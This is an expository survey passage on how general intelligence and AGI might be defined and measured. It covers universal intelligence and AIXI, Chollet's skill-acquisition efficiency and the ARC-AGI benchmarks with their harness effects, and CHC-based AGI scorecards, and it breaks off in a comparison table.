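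Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI, when built on one reference machine, can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on another. For any computable pattern of behaviour, they construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment they call "hell". This environment is normal as long as the agent follows the pattern, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on that machine starts with a strong belief in hell. Everything it observes while following the pattern is consistent with that belief, and it could test the belief only by departing from the pattern. It therefore follows the pattern for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. If the pattern is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI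 will be right a third of the time, while an agent that guesses by coin toss would be right half the time.

One can also manipulate an agent's score by changing how the measure weights environments, without changing the agent. Suppose 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment that gives no reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action and full reward if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of the machine that sets the weights.

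Nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by measuring how easily they can imitate one another, but the calculation has no solution. One could require that a machine have short programs for translating to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, which Hutter devised, is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

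These proofs show that some machines give absurd rankings, but not that an ordinary programming language would. However, Legg and Hutter had hoped to escape the choices that designers of intelligence tests make about which abilities to include and how to weight them. Their definition still requires a choice of machine, though that single choice is less open to cultural bias than the many it replaces.

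### From a definition to a test

Since no program can calculate K, nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running every shorter candidate to see what it does. Some would never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they defined it by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

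In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test that avoids calculating K. They generated programs at random, symbol by symbol, and used each one as an environment. Any particular short program comes up more often than any particular long one, so simple environments get more weight. A plain average of an agent's scores therefore estimates its universal intelligence. Their reference machine ran a language with eight instructions, plus one they added for random events. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program twice, the second time with rewards and penalties swapped, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

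They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent came last, below one that tracked only the average reward of each action. Three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action in each situation, ranked next. A simplified, computable version of AIXI came first, but it learned slowly and did relatively worse in shorter trials.

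Minor changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, left the results much the same. This gives some reassurance that the choice of reference machine doesn't matter much, but the evidence all comes from one programming language. Legg and Veness acknowledge that a machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists, and one like Prolog, built around logical rules, would favour agents that are good at logic. Many of the environments with programs of about thirty symbols also seemed incomprehensible to them, so it is hard to know what abilities their test measures.

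José Hernández-Orallo had worked on such tests since the 1990s. His C-Test asks for the next letter in a series and calculates how complex each series is, using a substitute for K that also counts running time. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between one sequence that goes up and another that goes down. People's results on the test seemed reasonable, but to find the complexity of a 15-symbol program, the researchers had to run more than two trillion programs. Legg and Hutter's main objection is that the test requires only prediction, whereas an agent in the world has to act and explore.

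In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test for any intelligent being, whether animal, robot or extraterrestrial. An examiner could stop it at any time and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run. A year later they and several colleagues gave a related test to people and to a simple Q-learning program. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than the program. The environments had only three, six or nine states with random links between them, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. Few would conclude from this that the program was as intelligent as the people. A sample of abstract environments can look neutral and still miss most of what people are good at.

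### No free lunch

Some critics cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, to argue that no agent could be good in every environment. The theorems show that no method of search or learning beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose an agent must predict the last digit of a three-digit binary sequence that starts with 0, 0. If all eight three-digit sequences are equally likely, predicting 0 is no better than predicting 1, because 000 is as likely as 001. But if 000, the more regular sequence, is twice as likely as 001, an agent that predicts 0 will be right two times in three.

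Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, because it doesn't weight environments equally. They are right, but their answer shows how much the definition depends on Occam's razor. AIXI has the best expected score if simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and we can't prove mathematically that the real world is like that.

An agent can also do better than AIXI by knowing its surroundings in advance. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a passenger would not want AIXI to drive the car. Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments that had nothing to do with driving. Hutter had proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another, but Leike and Hutter later proved the same of every agent, so the result does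 not set AIXI apart.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition assumes a finished agent, a fixed environment and a given goal, whereas real agents develop gradually and partly work out their goals as they go along. They think the definition therefore excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may change in response to the agent's own. This seems too strong, because a program can simulate an opponent that learns. But a world containing a second AIXI would not be computable, so AIXI, the theory's ideal agent, can't consider the hypothesis that its environment contains another agent like itself.

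### Generality relative to a set of tasks

If every ranking depends on a choice of weights, one option is to state the choice openly instead of looking for a universal one. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined until someone specifies the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use, such as computing power, memory, time and outside tools. Generality is then good performance across that distribution of tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure is a special case of this scheme, with computable environments as the tasks, 2^(−K) as the frequencies, total reward as the score and no limit on resources.

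Majumdar rejects two common short definitions. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible to meet if it includes problems that no computer can solve. If it covers only a restricted class of problems, the definition's meaning depends entirely on which problems are in that class.

The paper also proves that generality is fragile. Suppose a definition requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on 95.5%. If the mix of tasks shifts by one percentage point from those it can do to those it can't, its success rate falls to 94.5% and it no longer counts as an AGI. Majumdar uses the term "cliff set" for a group of failures that a tiny shift can expose. This fragility comes largely from the pass mark, and reporting the success rate instead of a verdict would show only a one-point decline.

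Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI in this sense. A system can't reliably certify itself as an AGI either. The argument adapts a classic theorem about what programs can't determine about other programs' behaviour. People can still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds.

A claim that a system is general can be checked if the tasks are listed, but the list may be too narrow to justify the word "general". Deep Blue, for example, would count as general if the only tasks were chess positions. People who want a less arbitrary standard usually choose the range of things that humans can do.

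### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then a leading AI researcher at Meta, doubts that humans can serve as a standard of generality. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised, and said that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. On a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

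Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he regards both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, so in theory such systems could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

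In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They find it far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult to write. They think people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

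Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines sets a very low bar. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also learn anything computable by trying every possible program in turn, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. The argument that people can handle only a fraction of all problems is weak too, because it counts every problem equally. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and there are 2^1,024 ways to assign a yes or no to each combination, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these assignments have no pattern, so no learner could predict an answer it had not already seen, and people's inability to do so is little evidence that their intelligence is narrow.

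Chess is better evidence against human generality, because its rules are simple and machines play it much better than people do. But people invented chess, which is good evidence of their breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues believe that people adapt well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but people have also learned to do algebra and design aircraft, which their ancestors didn't need to do to survive. People are far from universal, but they can learn a much wider range of things than any other animal, which makes them general in Goertzel's comparative sense. A definition can therefore use human breadth as its standard, as long as it doesn't claim that people can learn everything.

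Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing generality as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that they can't. They dismiss Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter's Υ is a scale on which a machine can score higher or lower without mastering everything, and a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight.

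Goldfeder and colleagues also base their case for specialists on limited resources. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on a single problem. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks share a structure, but can make the model worse at each task if they compete for its capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to separate AIs. They acknowledge that some large models already send different queries to different specialised parts of the network. They count this as specialisation, but someone who uses such a model has a single system that does many things. Whether the model is one generalist or several specialists depends on whether one counts the whole network or each part as a system.

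The proposal still faces the problem of how to weight tasks. Outside the human range, only tasks with "utility" count, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open whether that means economic value, what society agrees on or something else. A machine that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would also be an AGI by most definitions, even if it was a specialist at any given moment, because its breadth would lie in what it could learn. Goldfeder and colleagues would therefore measure how fast a system acquires new skills, which is close to an idea the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019.

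## Should a definition measure skill or the ability to learn?

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult when they discuss the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Children learn quickly, but they know little and make mistakes that an adult would avoid, including mistakes in reasoning. Legg and Hutter think the answer depends on how much time one allows. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have seen it before, and someone with unlimited time can solve it by trying every possibility, which takes little intelligence. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

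The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the knowledge and abilities a person has built up "crystallised intelligence", and the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems "fluid intelligence". An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but usually has less crystallised intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) finds the same split in definitions of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans", which includes playing chess. McCarthy, as Hernández-Orallo paraphrases him, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen", which a program built only to play chess can't do.

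### Buying skill

Chollet's main complaint is that developers can give a machine a skill without making it any better at learning. One way is to build in the knowledge. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes a program that prints the answer, the program will pass the test, but the only intelligence involved was the engineer's. The other way is to supply enormous amounts of practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right responses, and handles each new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data, but it would still be useless at a game it had not practised.

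His main real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games. It played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100, while a strong human player can play well with an unfamiliar character on the first attempt. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably.

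Like skill at chess, skill at Dota 2 is good evidence of wider ability only in people, because they can't practise for the equivalent of 45,000 years as the machine did. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a machine to do a particular task, but he objects to using it as a measure of intelligence.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His definition accounts for three quantities that a test of skill leaves out. Priors are what a system knows about a task before training. Experience is the useful new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training covered.

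Like Legg and Hutter, he uses Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length. He expresses each of the three quantities as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long. If someone who already had the untrained system would need only 900 more bits to write it, the system's priors are 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. To measure experience, he adds up the missing bits that the data at each training step could have supplied to a perfect learner. Repeated information counts against a system only if the system hasn't already absorbed it.

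Generalisation difficulty is how much more one would have to write to turn the shortest program that performs perfectly in training into one that also handles the real task. Chollet illustrates this with two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point, at −0.1, is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly. Preparing for unexpected cases takes extra length, which is why, Chollet remarks, a ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most candy would not be well educated.

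In simplified form, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

"Value" is how much the evaluators care about the task. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, counting as zero any in which the system never reaches the required skill.

Imagine three programs that all end up winning 80% of their games at the same card game. The first learns in ten lessons. The second takes in only a tenth of what each lesson offers and needs a hundred. The third came with a complete strategy built in. If each lesson offers 4% of the solution, and value and skill are both set at 1, the scores are:

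| Program | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Built-in strategy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three programs would tie in a card tournament. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner scores eight times as high as the slow one, and the third program scores zero because it never had to go beyond what it was given.

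This result is odd if one wants to choose a program for a job. A doctor who recognises a disease at a glance would show less intelligence than a student who worked it out from a few cases, though most patients would prefer the doctor. As with universal intelligence, nobody can compute the formula exactly. Chollet offers it as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, takes a similar view. It doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

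### Why the tasks are human ones

Chollet thinks that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", whereas Legg and Hutter tried to avoid human standards. He compares the mind with the body. Human bodies evolved for running on the savannah and can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they would be useless on Venus and in most of the rest of the universe. Chollet thinks minds are adaptable within similar limits. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and cannot do it in four.

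Chollet limits his measure to human tasks because he thinks people can't yet assess any others. A fair comparison requires the person and the machine to start with similar knowledge. He takes his list of that knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It proposes that infants are born assuming that objects hold together and persist and that some are agents with goals, and that they have a basic sense of small numbers and of spatial relations such as inside and outside. A test should rely on no other knowledge, which rules out even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

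Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled what infants know. His rules also fit today's machines badly. He wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and a language model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written.

### Insufficient knowledge and resources

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this definition, a machine that already knows the answer, or has time to check every possibility, doesn't need intelligence. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, would not qualify as intelligent because its computing power is unlimited.

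Legg and Hutter reply that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every real agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, say because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence by the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, no one would think it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

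The "superfluous" half of this argument is weaker. All real systems have limited resources, but some use far more than others, and a definition can take account of the amount. The rat example is better, but it concerns only the machinery and doesn't show that practice is irrelevant. Most people would think the rat slow if it needed a thousand years of lessons to learn what a child learns in a week.

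Chollet's formula counts information but not computing power, time or energy, which he mentions as possible additions, so the rat is no objection to it. Legg and Hutter also reward fast learning to some extent. They point out that a "data efficient" agent, one that learns quickly from past data, scores higher on their measure. They differ from Chollet mainly over priors. An agent that came with the right habits for simple environments would do at least as well on their measure as one that had to learn them, while Chollet would mark the first agent down.

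Each definition has a practical advantage. Legg and Hutter's can be used to rank any two agents by results alone, without knowing how they were made. Chollet's explains why a program that plays a game at champion level may be poor evidence of progress in AI, but applying it requires knowing what went into the system, and AI companies seldom publish their training data. Wang's suits engineers, whose machines always have too little time and information, though the quoted sentence gives no way to measure how much more intelligent one machine is than another.

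### What the ARC-AGI tests ask for

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. It might complete a symmetrical pattern, or extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct. Since each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, neither memory nor practice was supposed to help much. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

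The later versions come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Still grids, up to 30 by 30 | Still grids, up to 30 by 30 | Turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid |
| The solver must | Infer a rule from a few examples | Combine several rules or steps | Discover the controls, rules and goal by playing |
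| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Score depends on | Puzzles solved | Puzzles solved | Levels completed and number of moves |

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of the three to Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience a player needs. In 2019 he had listed the lack of interaction as a weakness of the first version. The games come without instructions, and each has at least six levels that build on one another. A player that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit for a level, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Only moves that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

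ARC Prize describes all these tests as fully solvable by people, but the average person does not solve every puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers required that at least two members of the public solve each puzzle. In an independent study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, however, crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of the first version.

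### How the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became much larger over the next few years but barely improved on the test. In 2024 a contest entry reached 53.5% with a method that keeps training the model during the test. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, were the first commercial models to improve sharply. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize.

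ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, and that the winner of the 2026 contest, where programs have to run offline on modest hardware, scored 91.25%.

Some of this progress may be skill that developers trained into their models. Once a model has practised enough similar puzzles, a test of its ability to learn measures its skill instead. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta.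 Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

Similar scores can also come from very different amounts of training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles, and it scored 44% on the public evaluation set. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a general-purpose model from NVIDIA, scored 22.7% in ARC Prize's own tests in October 2026. The comparison is rough because the two models took different sets of puzzles, but the small model clearly learned a lot from very little data. But it can only solve grid puzzles, so its efficiency covers a tiny range of tasks.

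Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a full score in September.

### One model, two scores

Astra's result depends on its harness, the software around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools a model can use and what information it keeps between requests. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness, the "provider adapter", also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score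 of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

Those two figures come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both are at the maximum, where Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so preserving its reasoning helped far more than increasing the effort.

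OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the company reported being puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score on the public games.

The right score depends on what one is trying to measure. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But a person who forgot everything after each move except a page of notes would also play badly, and the people who set the human baseline didn't have that restriction. Chollet's own formalism supports scoring the whole system, adapter included, since he defines an intelligent system as one with an internal state that it updates after every step. The adapter supplies memory but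 no knowledge of the games, so Astra still had to work out for itself whatever it learned about them.

The model's contribution is harder to separate from the software's when the software does more. In another harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and combat simulators for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an open model whose agents kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component.

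The choice of harness can reverse a ranking of models. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2% to Astra's 70.3%. A claim that one model learns better than another is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

### Why a full score would not prove AGI

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for each level from those who completed it. The foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

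ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the second half of that definition on these games, but the games don't show that it met the first half. They are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal, whereas a new job or a scientific problem often has none of these features. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

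The move count also covers only part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience inside the game, but not what the model learned beforehand. The designers tried to keep that knowledge from helping by avoiding words, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games, but they can't measure how much it still helped. The count also leaves out computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game if spread over the 55 games in the set that *Schema* (2026) lists for the organisers' own tests. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so people were still well ahead if resources belong in the definition.

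The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between machines and people, and it builds a new test whenever the old one stops showing a gap. Under this method, no single test could establish that a machine is an AGI. The best evidence would be that designers kept looking for things people learn more efficiently than the machine and could no longer find any. The foundation is still looking, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

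## What does a list of human cognitive abilities include and leave out?

Chollet's definition concentrates on one ability, learning. Other researchers list all the abilities they think make up human intelligence and test a machine on each. In 1994 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement on intelligence in the *Wall Street Journal*, signed by 52 researchers. It described intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Microsoft researchers who used this description to assess GPT-4 in 2023 found it vague, because it gives no way to measure or compare the abilities. The words "among other things" also leave the list open, so nobody could use it to show that a machine had every ability that intelligence requires.

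### How psychologists built their list

Psychologists built a more systematic list from the results of mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, *g*, that affects performance on every test to some degree. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have only *g* in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

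Suppose reasoning scores have a correlation of 0.72 with vocabulary and 0.45 with speed, while vocabulary and speed have a correlation of 0.40. Loadings on *g* of 0.9 for reasoning, 0.8 for vocabulary and 0.5 for speed would produce these figures, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A spelling test with a loading of 0.7 should then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with vocabulary. If the correlation is 0.75 instead, the two tests probably share something besides *g*, such as skill with words, and the analyst adds a narrower factor to account for it. Psychologists call this procedure factor analysis.

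Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence grew out of such work, and his student John Horn added further abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and in 1993 arranged the results in three layers. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of all three, has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and *g* at the top. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that reasoning typically has a high loading on *g* and processing speed a lower one. Most modern IQ tests draw on CHC theory.

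Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If everyone did equally well on a test, its scores could not correlate with anything, so the analysis could not identify the ability behind it. Hardly any healthy adult forgets overnight who their colleagues are, for example, so testing this would reveal little about people, though it might be very useful for assessing a machine. A list of abilities found this way could therefore omit things that all people can do and some machines can't.

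### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted CHC theory to machines. The colleagues include Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They chose ten abilities and gave each 10% of the total score, so 100% means AGI. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

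| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Supply the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
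| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

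Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for each ability among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two points for induction and the one for adaptation, which includes the card-sorting task. In memory retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got four of the six points for fluency but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts. One task is to name the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign.

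More than half of GPT-5's points, 29 out of 57, came from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. These are largely school subjects, and models can learn most of them from text. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted the three as a single ability, making eight in all, GPT-5 would have averaged 47%. The score therefore depends on how finely one divides the list, so giving every ability the same weight is not neutral.

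GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage because developers freeze the network after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the people who use it. A large working memory can mask this weakness during a very long conversation, but the model starts the next session without any of it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of one strength to hide a weakness a "capability contortion." They argue that a huge working memory takes too much computation and is too unreliable to replace storage when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

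*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which one of the definition's co-authors helped write, goes through the gaps one by one. For example, GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, where people average 88.9%. GPT-4o, a model from the previous year, had scored 43.8%. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most such gaps and thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough.

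In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the commentator Benjamin Todd predicts that the later GPT-5.4 will do better, especially on memory, when it runs in software that lets it act as an agent. The zero for adaptation is probably out of date too, because GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC Prize games, which also require a player to discover unstated rules. The 57% figure describes one model from August 2025 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

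### A profile instead of a total

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a list that draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing a mistake. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, and include planning and resisting habitual responses. The list also has two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones.

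The framework tests a system in three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, their answers should be private so developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

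The result is a cognitive profile of ten separate percentages. If a system beats 99% of people at reasoning, 80% at perception and 20% at learning, Burnell and colleagues would not average the three. In their view, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. They expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

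Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three imaginary systems but not of any real system, because many of the tests did not exist. In their announcement, they offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues could publish scores immediately because they let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals.

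### Where the two lists differ

Both lists have ten headings, but they divide up the mind quite differently.

| | List of October 2025 | DeepMind's list of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
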